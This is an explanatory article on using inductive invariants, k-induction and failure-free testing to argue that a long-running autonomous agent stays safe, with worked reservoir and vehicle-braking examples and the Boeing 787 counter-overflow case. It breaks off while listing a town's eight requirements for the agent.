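# Inductive invariants as safety guarantees for any length of operation, and the assumptions they rest on

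## States, steps and safety properties

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds when a system starts and that no single step of the system can break. Computer scientists and control engineers use such conditions to prove that a system will never do some particular bad thing, however long it runs. Such proofs are useful for agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings, choose actions and carry them out without a person approving each one. Suppose an agent has to run for 30 years without oversight, and its builders want to know before release that it will behave throughout. They may be able to watch it for a year first, but anything they conclude about year 29 has to come from reasoning about how the agent and its surroundings work.

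Suppose an agent controls the water level in a reservoir. Once an hour, it reads the level and sets an outlet gate to remove part of the difference from a target level. The operators' one firm requirement is that the level stay within a metre of the target for all 30 years. Water spills over the dam if the level goes above that range, and the town's intake runs dry if it falls below.

### States and steps

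Reasoning of this kind starts from a formal model whose basic unit is the state, meaning everything the model records about the agent and its environment at one moment. For the reservoir, the state consists of the water level, the position of the gate, the contents of the agent's memory and the point the agent has reached in its program. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, counts that point as part of the state, just like the program's variables. The agent can act differently at two moments with identical memory contents if its program is at different lines.

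An initial state is any state in which the system may start. If operators may switch the agent on at any level within ten centimetres of the target, the model has a range of initial states. A step is a move the model allows from one state to the next, and the transition relation is the set of all steps. It is a relation rather than a function because a state can have more than one possible successor. For example, the same level and gate setting can lead to one new level after a dry hour and another after a cloudburst, and the relation contains both steps.

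*Lecture 4 and 7*, a set of University of Washington teaching notes on such models, represents each model as a directed graph, possibly infinite, with states as points and steps as arrows. A trace is a path through this graph that begins in an initial state. A state is reachable if some trace passes through it. The model can describe a level five metres above target, but the operators want to know whether the system can reach that state. The horizon is the length of operation that a claim covers, in steps or in years. At one step an hour, 30 years is about 263,000 steps.

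The possible steps from a state depend only on that state, so the modeller has to include in it everything from the past that can affect the future. This matters more the longer the agent runs. If silt slowly narrows the reservoir's outlet, a model that stays accurate beyond the first year must either include the amount of silt in the state or have a transition relation that allows for both a clean and a clogged outlet at every hour.

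### What decides the next state

The transition relation combines the agent's code, the hardware that runs it, and the world model, the formal description of how the environment can respond.

The builders wrote the code themselves, but the steps it produces also depend on the machine that runs it. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, opened by claiming that one can in principle deduce from a program's text everything that follows from running it "in any given environment". That environment includes the machine's arithmetic. A computer holds whole numbers only up to some maximum, and Hoare listed three conventions for a sum that exceeds it: the operation may never complete, the result may stay at the maximum, or the result may wrap round and start again from zero. If the reservoir agent counted its hours of service in a 16-bit memory cell, whose largest value is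 65,535, it would reach that value after about seven and a half years, and what it did in the following hour would depend on the machine's convention.

Hoare thought that once people had proved the program, its compiler (the software that translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware design correct, they could predict results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". That is reasonable for the program he worked through, which divides one whole number by another, because nothing outside such a program acts on it while it runs. But a river acts on the reservoir every hour, so the world model has to include how much water can flow in, how much the gate can let out, and how far the level moves as a result. People have to measure or assume these figures, because they can't deduce them from a text as they can a program's behaviour.

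The sentence "this agent keeps the level within a metre" is therefore a claim about the combination of some code, a machine and a model of a river. If the owners install the same code at another dam, the transition relation is different and the old proof does not apply, although the agent may still do well there.

### Safety properties

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, so that any violation shows up at a definite moment. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, stated this formally. They treat a property as a set P of infinite sequences of states, namely the sequences that comply with it. (A run that stops fits this scheme too: its final state repeats for ever.) P is a safety property if every sequence σ outside P has some finite opening stretch σᵢ, consisting of its first i states, that no continuation β can put right:

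σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

The metre limit fits this definition. If the level first passes the limit in hour 70,000, the violation occurs in that hour, and perfect control afterwards does not undo it.

Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property requires only that the bad thing be discrete, with an identifiable point at which it happens. A rule that the gate must never open on a Sunday is as much a safety property as the metre limit. A proof of a safety property is therefore only as useful as the property someone chose, and calling it a safety property doesn't mean they chose well.

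A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the level returns to the target after every storm. No finite stretch of operation can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later.

### Invariants and inductive invariants

An invariant is a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. If "the level is within a metre of the target" is an invariant of the reservoir model, then the model meets the operators' requirement at every horizon, including 30 years. Finding out whether it is an invariant is difficult because there may be infinitely many traces, and nobody can check every state in all of them.

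An inductive invariant is a condition that people can check without knowing which states are reachable. Write S₀ for the set of initial states and s → s′ for a step. A set of states I is an inductive invariant if

- S₀ ⊆ I, and
- whenever s ∈ I and s → s′, then s′ ∈ I.

The requirement on steps applies to every state in I, including states the system never reaches. Every inductive invariant is an invariant, by induction on the number of steps, but the converse is false, as an example from the University of Washington notes shows. A robot starts at the point (0, 5) on a grid. At each step it moves either north, one square up, or southeast, one square right and one down. A circular danger zone of radius 3 surrounds the origin. The robot never enters it, so "the robot is outside the circle" is an invariant, but it is not inductive. The point (0, −4) is outside the circle, and a move north from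 there leads to (0, −3), on the circle's edge. The robot can never reach (0, −4), but the condition "outside the circle" does not exclude that point.

The remedy is to prove a stronger condition. The robot starts with x + y = 5, a move north raises the sum by one, and a move southeast leaves it unchanged, so x + y ≥ 5 is an inductive invariant. Every point that satisfies it is more than 3 units from the origin. The inductive condition is usually stronger than the original requirement, as it is here.

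Something similar can happen at the reservoir. Suppose the agent reads the level at the end of each hour, stores the figure, and uses it to set the gate in the next hour. Suppose also that the water is just under the upper limit, but the stored reading is that of a nearly empty reservoir. This state satisfies the condition because the level is within the metre. The agent then closes the gate to let the reservoir fill, and an hour later the level is over the limit. The system never reaches such a state if the sensor works, so the metre limit may well be an invariant, but it is not inductive. Adding "and the stored reading equals the actual level" excludes this state, and the longer condition is inductive provided that the gate can handle the inflows that the world model allows. The added clause also makes explicit the assumption that the sensor works.

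Control theorists know the idea as a positively invariant set. In *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, Ghorbal and Sogokon (2022) describe the two notions as analogous. For systems governed by differential equations, they define a positively invariant set as one that no solution starting inside it can leave in the future. The definition doesn't require a system to start inside the set, so anyone who applies it to a particular system must check that separately. Their setting also treats time as continuous, which matters for a reservoir because its level changes during the hour. An hourly model misses a brief excursion between two readings unless the modeller has allowed for one.

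Continuous time has no next state, so invariance is checked at the boundary of the set instead. Ghorbal and Sogokon trace the basic result to Mitio Nagumo in 1942. If the set is closed and the equations have unique solutions, the set is positively invariant exactly when the motion at every boundary point is directed inward or along the boundary. When outside disturbances act on the system, as the river does here, control theorists commonly speak of a robust positively invariant set.

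### Origins

People proved things about programs by attaching conditions to them well before anyone spoke of inductive invariants. Leroy (2021), in the Collège de France lecture *How can we reason about software?*, begins the history with Alan Turing's *Checking a large routine* of 1949. Later authors built on the form in Floyd's (1967) *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. Floyd drew a program as a flowchart and attached a proposition to each line connecting two boxes. The prover shows, for each box, that if control enters along a line whose proposition is true, it leaves, if at all, along a line whose proposition is then true. It follows by induction on the number of commands executed that if the proposition is true where control enters the program, each later proposition is true when control reaches it. Floyd claimed no originality for this and credited ideas of Perlis and Gorn.

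Lamport points out that Floyd's many propositions amount to one inductive invariant, though Floyd never described them that way. If Pₐ is the proposition on line a, the invariant is that, for every line a, Pₐ is true whenever control is at a. Hoare adapted the method from flowcharts to program text. Under his rule for loops, if one pass through the loop preserves a condition, any number of passes preserves it.

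Floyd and Hoare were mainly concerned with programs that finish. For them, a program was correct if it gave the right answer when it stopped, with a separate proof that it did stop. That notion is of little use for an agent meant to keep running. Lamport had the same difficulty with multiprocess programs, in which several processes run side by side and which mostly have no end. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) generalized giving the right answer on stopping to safety, and stopping itself to liveness. He took the two names from the theory of Petri nets, a way of modelling concurrent systems. In a note on the paper, Lamport credits Ed Ashcroft's 1975 paper with introducing the idea of invariance.

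Lamport's opening example from 1977 closely resembles the reservoir. A producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, a consumer takes messages out, and both run in endless loops. Lamport proved that the number of messages always stays between 0 and b. His proof needed a check that Floyd's single-process programs did not. A condition may be true when the consumer reaches some point in its program, but a step by the producer may make it false before the consumer moves again. So the prover has to show that no step of one process can make a condition attached to the other false. The river acts like a second process alongside the reservoir agent, because it keeps delivering water whatever line of its program the agent has reached.

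The definitions of 1977 were informal. Lamport defined safety rigorously in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness a year later. They also proved that every property, defined as a set of sequences, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" splits into "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it stops". The split is useful because the two kinds of property need different kinds of proof. The evidence for this match was practical experience until *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gave it a formal basis. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease for ever, as Floyd had done to show that programs stop. A safety property, such as the reservoir's metre limit, needs an invariant.

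## How a check of one step covers every later step

To prove a safety property with an inductive invariant, the prover picks a condition on states, here called Inv, and establishes three things:

- Start: every initial state satisfies Inv.
- Step: every step from a state that satisfies Inv ends in a state that satisfies Inv.
- Safety: every state that satisfies Inv is safe.

The start and step obligations define an inductive invariant, and the safety obligation connects Inv to the property that the operators care about. *Safety Requirements* (Alur and Tinelli, 2020), a set of lecture notes on embedded systems, gives these three obligations as the standard proof rule and calls Inv an inductive strengthening of the property.

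Every reachable state s is the end of some trace s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ that starts in an initial state, so we can show that s satisfies Inv by induction on n. If n = 0, then s is itself an initial state and satisfies Inv by the start obligation. Now suppose that every n-step trace from an initial state ends in a state that satisfies Inv, and consider a trace with one more step. The state before the last step satisfies Inv by supposition, so the last state does too, by the step obligation. Every reachable state therefore satisfies Inv and, by the safety obligation, is safe.

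The number n appears in this argument but not in the three obligations. The step obligation covers any single step from a state that satisfies Inv, including the reservoir agent's first hour and its last hour in year 30. Checking the obligations therefore takes the same work for 30 years of operation as for a day. This assumes that one transition relation covers the whole period, including any years in which silt has narrowed the outlet.

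### The reservoir calculation

Let x be the deviation of the water level from its target, in metres, at the start of an hour. During the hour the agent removes a tenth of x, while the river, the rain and the town's consumption together change the level by some amount w. The next deviation is

x′ = 0.9x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.06.

The level is safe if |x| ≤ 1. In this simplified version, the sensor is exact and the gate responds at once, so x is the whole state.

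The obvious candidate for Inv is the safety requirement itself, |x| ≤ 1. The start obligation holds because operators switch the agent on within ten centimetres of the target, and the safety obligation holds trivially. For the step obligation, suppose |x| ≤ 1. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.9|x| + |w| ≤ 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96,

which is within the metre. That completes the proof for one hour, and equally for the 263,000 hours in 30 years.

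The calculation covers every sequence of values of w within the bound, including one in which w is 0.06 every hour for 30 years, so it does not depend on wet hours being rare or on a dry spell following a storm. If the level starts ten centimetres high in such a run, its deviation after n hours is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ metres. The deviation climbs towards 0.6 but never reaches it, because at 0.6 the agent would remove six centimetres an hour, as much as the river adds. The proof does depend on the figure 0.06, which comes from the world model. If the bound were above 0.1, the step check would fail.

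Suppose the town now asks for a tighter limit of half a metre. The step check fails, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.51. Mitra (2026), in *Principles of Safe Autonomy*, points out that such a failure shows only that the condition cannot be established in this way, not that it is false. Here the condition is false, because under the worst inflow the level passes half a metre in the sixteenth hour.

### Strengthening: the braking example

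The same failure can occur with a true property, as it did for the robot on the grid. Another example is a vehicle driving towards a wall, with a controller that makes a decision once per cycle and always brakes in time. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, and b the deceleration when braking. The safety requirement is d ≥ 0, meaning that the vehicle never passes the wall's position. Because the controller brakes in time, this is an invariant.

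The condition d ≥ 0 is not inductive because it doesn't limit the speed. A vehicle one metre from the wall at 20 metres per second satisfies it. If b is 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop, so d is negative a second later. The controller would never have let the vehicle get into that state, but the step obligation covers every state that satisfies d ≥ 0.

The remedy is to put into the condition what the controller actually maintains, which is enough room to stop. A vehicle braking from speed v covers v²/2b before it stops, so the stronger condition is

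v² ≤ 2bd.

The safety obligation holds because v² is never negative, so d can't be negative either. The start obligation now requires the vehicle to begin with enough room to stop. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) places the same requirement on its initial states, because no controller can guarantee safety from a state where a violation is already unavoidable.

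The step obligation has two cases. Suppose first that the vehicle brakes for a time t. Its speed becomes v − bt and its distance becomes d − vt + bt²/2. Substituting these into the condition gives

(v − bt)² − 2b(d − vt + bt²/2) = v² − 2bd.

The terms in t cancel, so braking leaves v² − 2bd unchanged. If the condition v² ≤ 2bd held before braking, it still holds afterwards. Once the vehicle has stopped, neither v nor d changes. The controller lets the vehicle drive on at constant speed for a cycle of length T only if v² ≤ 2b(d − vT), which means that the condition will still hold at the end of the cycle. Every step therefore preserves the condition, which completes the proof.

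Published proofs about vehicles follow this pattern. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving* uses the invariant that the distance to a critical position is at least the minimal braking distance, and the controller tests whether there will be enough room after one more full cycle. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives a more recent proof in the same prover. In its model, the controller decides and then the vehicle moves according to differential equations, and this cycle repeats any number of times. The safety proof examines a single repetition. Proving that the vehicle reaches its target, which is a liveness property, required a separate argument split into three cases by initial speed.

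A condition that passes the step check too easily can also be a sign that the model hides a fault in the controller. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) discusses a model in which the position the vehicle must not pass can change every cycle, on the assumption that each new position leaves room to brake. A faulty controller may never crash in such a model, because the assumption excludes the runs in which it would. The weak condition "short of the critical position" then does not expose the fault. The stronger condition, the counterpart of v² ≤ 2bd, requires the controller itself to keep enough room to brake.

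### Bounded checking and k-induction

Finding a condition like v² ≤ 2bd takes some insight into the system. Keeping the original safety property and looking at more than one step at a time can require less insight. Bounded model checking and k-induction both do this, but they support very different claims about a 30-year horizon.

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within the first k steps. A program writes out a formula that is true of a sequence s₀, …, sₖ exactly when s₀ is an initial state, each state leads to the next, and at least one state is unsafe. A SAT solver then either finds such a sequence or proves that none exists. The method is good at finding faults, and chip makers adopted it within a few years of its introduction in 1999. But if the solver finds no violation, the result covers only the first k steps. For the reservoir with the half-metre limit, a bounded check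 of 15 hours would miss the violation in hour 16. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, reported that the solvers of the time usually could not reach faults more than 80 cycles deep in typical hardware designs. At one step an hour, 80 steps is a little over three days. Solvers have become much faster since, but a faster solver only allows a larger k. Biere and Kröning (2018), in *SAT-Based Model Checking*, note that the basic method misses any fault that needs more than k steps to appear.

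For a finite system, there is a k large enough that checking the first k steps proves the property for every later step. Biere and colleagues call it the completeness threshold. For a safety property like the metre limit, it is the number of steps within which the system can reach every reachable state. This number can be enormous. A 64-bit counter that goes up by one each step takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 steps to reach its last value. The reservoir model has no such threshold, because its level can take infinitely many values and the range it can reach grows a little every hour, for ever.

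k-induction keeps the bounded check and adds an induction step to it. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, gave the first proper account of the method. According to Sheeran, in *SAT-based verification*, Stålmarck invented the basic version while listening to a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs about circuits. It has two obligations:

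- Base: in every run, the first k states are safe.
- Step: whenever k safe states follow one another, every possible next state is safe.

With k = 1, k-induction is ordinary induction on the safety property. The base is a bounded check. The step differs from a bounded check only in that its k states may begin anywhere, not just at an initial state. The conclusion therefore holds for every horizon, since the base covers the first k states and the same step then covers state k + 1, state k + 2, and so on. Starting anywhere also means that the step can fail for a true property, because the k states may be ones that the system never reaches.

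The braking example shows why checking a longer run of states helps. Suppose the vehicle cannot exceed 30 metres per second, b is still 5, and a cycle lasts one second. In any sequence of states short of the wall that leads to a crash, every state must violate v² ≤ 2bd, because a state that satisfies the inequality never leads to a crash. The controller brakes in each of these states, so the speed falls by 5 metres per second each cycle. Starting from 30 metres per second, there can be at most six such states, at speeds of 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5, before the vehicle stops or crashes. Since a sequence of seven is impossible, "short of the wall" passes the step obligation with k = 7, without anyone having to find the stopping-distance formula.

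The drawback is that k depends on details that have little to do with safety. If the controller decides ten times a second, the same argument needs k = 61. If the model sets no maximum speed, no k is large enough, because a vehicle about to crash could have been braking for any length of time from a high enough starting speed. The condition v² ≤ 2bd passes with k = 1 in all of these cases.

Plain k-induction can also fail to prove a true property of a finite system. TU Graz's *Verifying Reachability Properties with 𝑘-induction* (2026) gives a three-state system in which the property is true but the induction step fails for every k. This can happen when an unreachable safe state has one transition to itself and another to an unsafe state, because a sequence can stay in the safe state for any number of steps before moving to the unsafe one. Sheeran and colleagues dealt with this by considering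 only sequences in which no state repeats. This restriction misses no violations, because a system that can reach an unsafe state can do so without visiting any state twice. With it, the method eventually gives an answer for every finite system. However, the solver has to compare every pair of states in the sequence, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of k.

In practice k often stays small. Sheeran and colleagues used the method to check that circuits sold by the chip maker Xilinx behaved exactly as specified. For a 64-bit counter, ordinary induction was enough and took about a second. A bounded check would have had to follow the counter through all its values to prove the same thing. A 1,000-bit Johnson counter, a circuit that cycles through 2,000 of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, needed sequences of only three states and took 44 seconds. Circuits with internal delays needed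 longer sequences. Adding one, two and three delay stages to an 11-bit counter raised the required number of consecutive states to 3, 7 and 11, and the time from 46 seconds to almost nine minutes.

Software is harder because most of a program's conceivable states are unreachable. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) gives the example of a loop counter that is never negative. The step obligation still covers negative values, for which the property may fail. The solution is again to strengthen the condition, by adding facts such as "the counter is at least zero" to what the step may assume. CPAchecker, a current verification tool, does this automatically by running k-induction alongside a separate generator of such facts, as *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) describes. This combination easily proves the guide's example programs safe, while bounded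 checking with an ever larger k does not.

### Why an inductive invariant always exists

A proof by k-induction can always be turned into a proof by ordinary induction. If a property passes with some k, then the condition "the system is safe now and cannot become unsafe within the next k − 1 steps" is an inductive invariant. For the vehicle with k = 7, this condition means that it will not hit the wall within six seconds. Since the vehicle can brake from any permitted speed in that time, the condition is equivalent to v² ≤ 2bd. According to *Safety Verification and Refutation by k-invariants and k-induction (extended version)* (2015), the ordinary invariant is often much more complicated than the property it replaces, so k-induction allows a simpler property but requires a more complicated check. The vehicle is an exception, because its ordinary invariant is one short inequality.

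Every true safety property that limits which states the system may enter has an inductive invariant, whether or not k-induction succeeds. Let R be the set of all reachable states. R contains the initial states, and every step from a state in R leads to a state in R. If the property is true, every state in R is also safe, so R meets the three obligations for Inv. Alur and Tinelli therefore call the proof rule complete as well as sound. If a prover fails to find an inductive invariant for a true property, either its search missed one or the language available for writing conditions cannot express one.

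R is seldom useful when defined only as the set of states the system can reach. That definition refers to all possible runs, so the prover must translate it into a condition on the variables before checking anything with it. This is easy for the reservoir, whose level can reach every deviation below 0.6 metres and no others, so R is the condition |x| < 0.6. For a large program, nobody may be able to describe R at all, but the proof doesn't require it. Any inductive set will do if it contains R and leaves out the unsafe states, and it can be much simpler than R. For the reservoir, |x| ≤ c works for every c from 0.6 to 1, so the operators' own limit of one metre was good enough.

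A second difficulty is that the invariant has to be expressible. Alur and Tinelli add to their completeness claim the warning that the required condition may not be representable in the chosen language. Suppose that a tool accepts only a single straight-line inequality between speed and distance. It cannot express v² ≤ 2bd, which is a curve, but for a vehicle with top speed V it can express

d ≥ (V/b)v.

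This condition is also inductive, because in each second of braking the left side falls by at most V metres and the right side falls by exactly V. But at 30 metres per second it requires 180 metres of free road, twice the 90 the vehicle needs to stop. A controller that starts braking at 100 metres is safe, but no proof that uses this condition can show that.

Mitra's proof for an automatic emergency brake includes the same factor of two. It adds a timer to the state to count the steps spent braking, and shows that v/b plus the timer never exceeds the initial speed divided by b. This bounds the braking time, which the proof multiplies by the initial speed to bound the stopping distance, as though the vehicle kept its initial speed until it stopped. The proof therefore applies only if the brake's sensor can detect an obstacle at twice the true stopping distance. A more exact invariant would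 let the same proof method cover a vehicle with a shorter-range sensor, so the choice of invariant affects which systems people can prove safe as well as how much work the proof takes.

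## What testing can show about decades of operation

The reservoir agent's builders could run it for a while and count the failures, instead of proving that it will keep the level within a metre. If it never fails during the test, they can calculate an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail in future. The limit depends on the length of the test and on an assumption about how the risk of failure changes with age.

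### The length of a failure-free test

The simplest assumption is a constant failure rate λ, which means that an agent still working is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its last. The probability that it runs for a time T without failing is then e^(−λT). Suppose the builders want to show that λ is below some target rate r. If λ were really r or more, the agent would have a probability of at most e^(−rT) of getting through the test. The builders choose T to make this probability 5%:

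e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = (ln 20)/r ≈ 3/r.

An agent that misses the target passes this test at most one time in twenty, so a pass gives 95% confidence that the agent meets it. *Likelihood ratio tests*, part of a reliability handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, lists the same factor of 3.00 in its table of test lengths. The factor falls to 2.30 for 90% confidence, and rises to 4.74 for 95% confidence with one failure allowed during the test.

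Suppose the town accepts at most a 1% chance that the agent fails at some point in 30 years. Then 1 − e^(−30r) = 0.01, which gives r = 0.000335 failures a year, or about one every 3,000 years. The test needs 2.996/0.000335, or about 8,940, failure-free agent-years, where an agent-year is one agent running for one year. A failure-free one-year trial of a single agent shows, at the same confidence, only that the agent's failure rate is below three a year.

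Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a test. Their observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After the system has run for a time t₀ without a failure, the observer gives it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without one. The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. After one year without a failure, the reservoir agent would have a one in 30 chance of getting through the other 29 years without one.

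By the same formula, the agent must run for 2,970 years without failure before the observer gives it a 99% chance of surviving the next 30. This is a third of the earlier figure because the requirement is weaker: the chance of failure must be 1% when averaged over the values the observer thinks λ might have, whereas the earlier calculation required 95% confidence that λ itself was low enough.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that their ignorant observer was unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They also worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, the observer had to give it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test added very little. Strong confidence after a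 short test has to come mostly from some other source, such as a proof.

### Limits for ultra-reliable software

Software doesn't wear out, but it can have a failure rate because inputs arrive unpredictably from its environment, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program's faults are there from the start, but it fails only when it receives an input that triggers one. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is about 1 − e^(−Kpt). This is the constant-rate model again, with λ = Kp.

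Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, called software ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in 10⁷ hours. The reservoir agent's target of 0.000335 failures a year, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, is in this range. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for its first failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such strict requirements can be reasonable for large fleets. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

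One way to shorten the test is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

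Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows so much because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause any. They cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output most of them agree on. If each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and some inputs are hard for every team to handle. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if joint failures occurred once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal any. They also described an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs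 and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

Butler and Finelli accepted that the amount of testing required may become manageable for systems that can be tested much faster than they operate. They meant systems that receive inputs rarely, which excludes flight control systems because they receive ten or more inputs a second. The reservoir agent makes one decision an hour, so it would make about 78 million decisions in 8,940 agent-years. A computer that simulated ten decisions a second would finish in three months.

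In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged the basic message of their paper still valid after 20 years, but agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the doubt is about the software that feeds the program its inputs and the means of judging whether its outputs are right. For the reservoir, that software has to simulate the river, so the test depends on a world model, as a proof does. The test also tries only some of the inflow sequences that the model allows, while the step check covers all of them.

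Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They meant to show how much failure-free operation a given claim requires. Whether that much is feasible depends on the system.

### Many copies and the effect of age

Under the constant-rate, or exponential, model, only the total running time counts. One machine running for 1,000 hours is equivalent to ten machines running for 100 hours each "as far as the exponential model is concerned", according to NIST. The builders could therefore collect their 8,940 agent-years by running 8,940 copies for one year.

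This works only for failures whose probability doesn't depend on age. A one-year test provides no evidence about what happens to an agent after its first year. A 16-bit hour counter, for example, would overflow after seven and a half years in every copy, but the whole fleet would pass the test. Builders who don't want to assume a constant rate can run 299 copies for the full 30 years, but the town wouldn't get the result until its agent was due for retirement. If the copies fail independently and each has more than a 1% chance of failing in that time, the chance that all 299 survive is below 5%, however the risk varies with age.

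A fault in the Boeing 787 airliner depended on age in this way. In the Federal Register of 1 May 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a software counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. If an operator had switched on the four main units at the same time, all four would enter that mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA said this could lead to loss of control. Having four units gave no protection, because they ran the same software and had been on for the same length of time.

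The FAA did not state the counter's size or what it counted. But a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second would pass its maximum value, 2³¹ − 1, after 248.55 days. The match suggests that this was the design but doesn't prove it.

If testers had run a thousand of these units for 30 days each, the fault would not have appeared, because it takes 248 days of continuous power. The test would have added up to 82 failure-free unit-years, enough under the constant-rate model for 95% confidence that a unit runs for at least 27 years on average between failures. Yet every unit left on would have failed within nine months. The same limit applies to aircraft in service. Catchpole reports in *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic* that Boeing had delivered 258 of the aircraft by then, but however many hours they had flown between them, only a unit left on for 248 days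 could show the fault.

An attempted proof exposes the overflow immediately, without waiting 248 days or simulating them. Let c be the number of ticks since the unit was last off, and M the largest number the counter can hold. The condition c ≤ M is true at the start, but when c = M, the next tick takes it to M + 1, so the step check fails. The model must include the counter's maximum for this to work. If the modeller treats c as a whole number that can grow forever, nothing in the model can overflow, and a proof that the generators keep running may succeed.

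In the interim, the FAA ordered operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. If the counter does count hundredths of a second, c then never exceeds 1,036,800,000, which is less than half of M. When the model includes the switch-offs, this tighter upper bound is an inductive invariant, but it depends on maintenance crews switching the power off on time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave operators 12 months from 20 November 2018 to fix the problem permanently by installing new software in all six generator control units on each aircraft. The switch-offs were no longer required after the software was installed.

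### Testing a late state early

The FAA reported that the Boeing fault was "identified during laboratory testing", but did not say whether the testers had run a unit for 248 days or used a quicker method.

A quicker method is to start the counter just below its limit. The Linux operating system counts clock ticks from start-up, and on 32-bit machines this count used to return to zero after 497 days. In the mailing-list thread *use 64 bit jiffies*, a participant mentioned reports of machines hanging when this happened, typically because a driver, the software for a particular device, had used the count incorrectly. Schmielau (2001), in *config option to debug jiffies wraps*, offered developers a setting that changed the counter's initial value so that it returned to zero after five minutes. Fifteen months later, Schmielau (2003), in *make jiffies wrap 5 min after boot*, proposed making the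 early return unconditional, so that driver writers would run into their own mistakes. Later versions of Linux contain the same setting.

The builders of the reservoir agent could likewise set its hour counter to 65,530 before a test, so that it overflowed within a day. This borrows an idea from the step check, which also examines steps from states in the middle of a run. But the builders would have to know that the counter existed and that its value might matter. Other effects of age are harder to set by hand. Butler and Finelli noted that if a system's failure rate changes over time, testers have to put it into states typical of each age and test each age separately. To test year 29 of the reservoir, the builders would need to know what the agent's memory, a worn gate and a silted outlet will be like by then.

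### Facts that the model leaves out

Testing has one clear advantage over proof because it runs the real system. A trial at the reservoir uses the actual chip, compiler, sensor, gate and river. If the gate sticks in frosty weather, a winter trial may reveal it even if nobody thought to include frost in the model. Likewise, a laboratory test of a real generator control unit uses the unit's real counter, which has a maximum value even if the counter in the engineers' model does not.

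Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce the mistakes that people and proof software make in proofs. The more fundamental problem, in their view, is that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, so even a flawless proof does not show that the description is right. Bridge engineers can allow for such errors by making the structure stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this works for software in general, because software often has no clear equivalent of load.

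The proof for the reservoir agent assumes that the river and the town change the level by at most six centimetres an hour. Suppose the true change exceeds this in one hour out of every thousand. Repeating the proof would never reveal this, but a year of measurements would be expected to include about nine such hours. If they occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 6,000. The actual chance is higher because these hours cluster during storms, but a year of measurements is still likely to reveal violations this frequent.

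A one-year trial will probably miss a flood that comes once a century on average. Such a flood has a 1% chance of occurring during the trial, but about a 26% chance during the agent's 30 years of service. The proof covers it only if the builders allowed for it when they chose the six-centimetre limit.

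## Which long-term safety requirements can be written as inductive invariants

The reservoir agent has so far had to meet one requirement, the metre limit. A real contract would contain others, and not all of them would concern the water level. Suppose the town writes down eight:

1. The level stays within a metre of its target.
2. Over its lifetime, the agent releases at most 3,000 kg of the chemical it uses against algae.
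3. The agent obeys every stop command within 60 seconds.
4. Operators can always bring the system to a safe stop.
5. A repair eventually follows any damage to the gate.
6. The private meter readings of individual households do not influence the bulletin that the agent publishes each day.
7. The probability of a failure within 30 years stays below 1%.
8. The agent acts for the residents' benefit.

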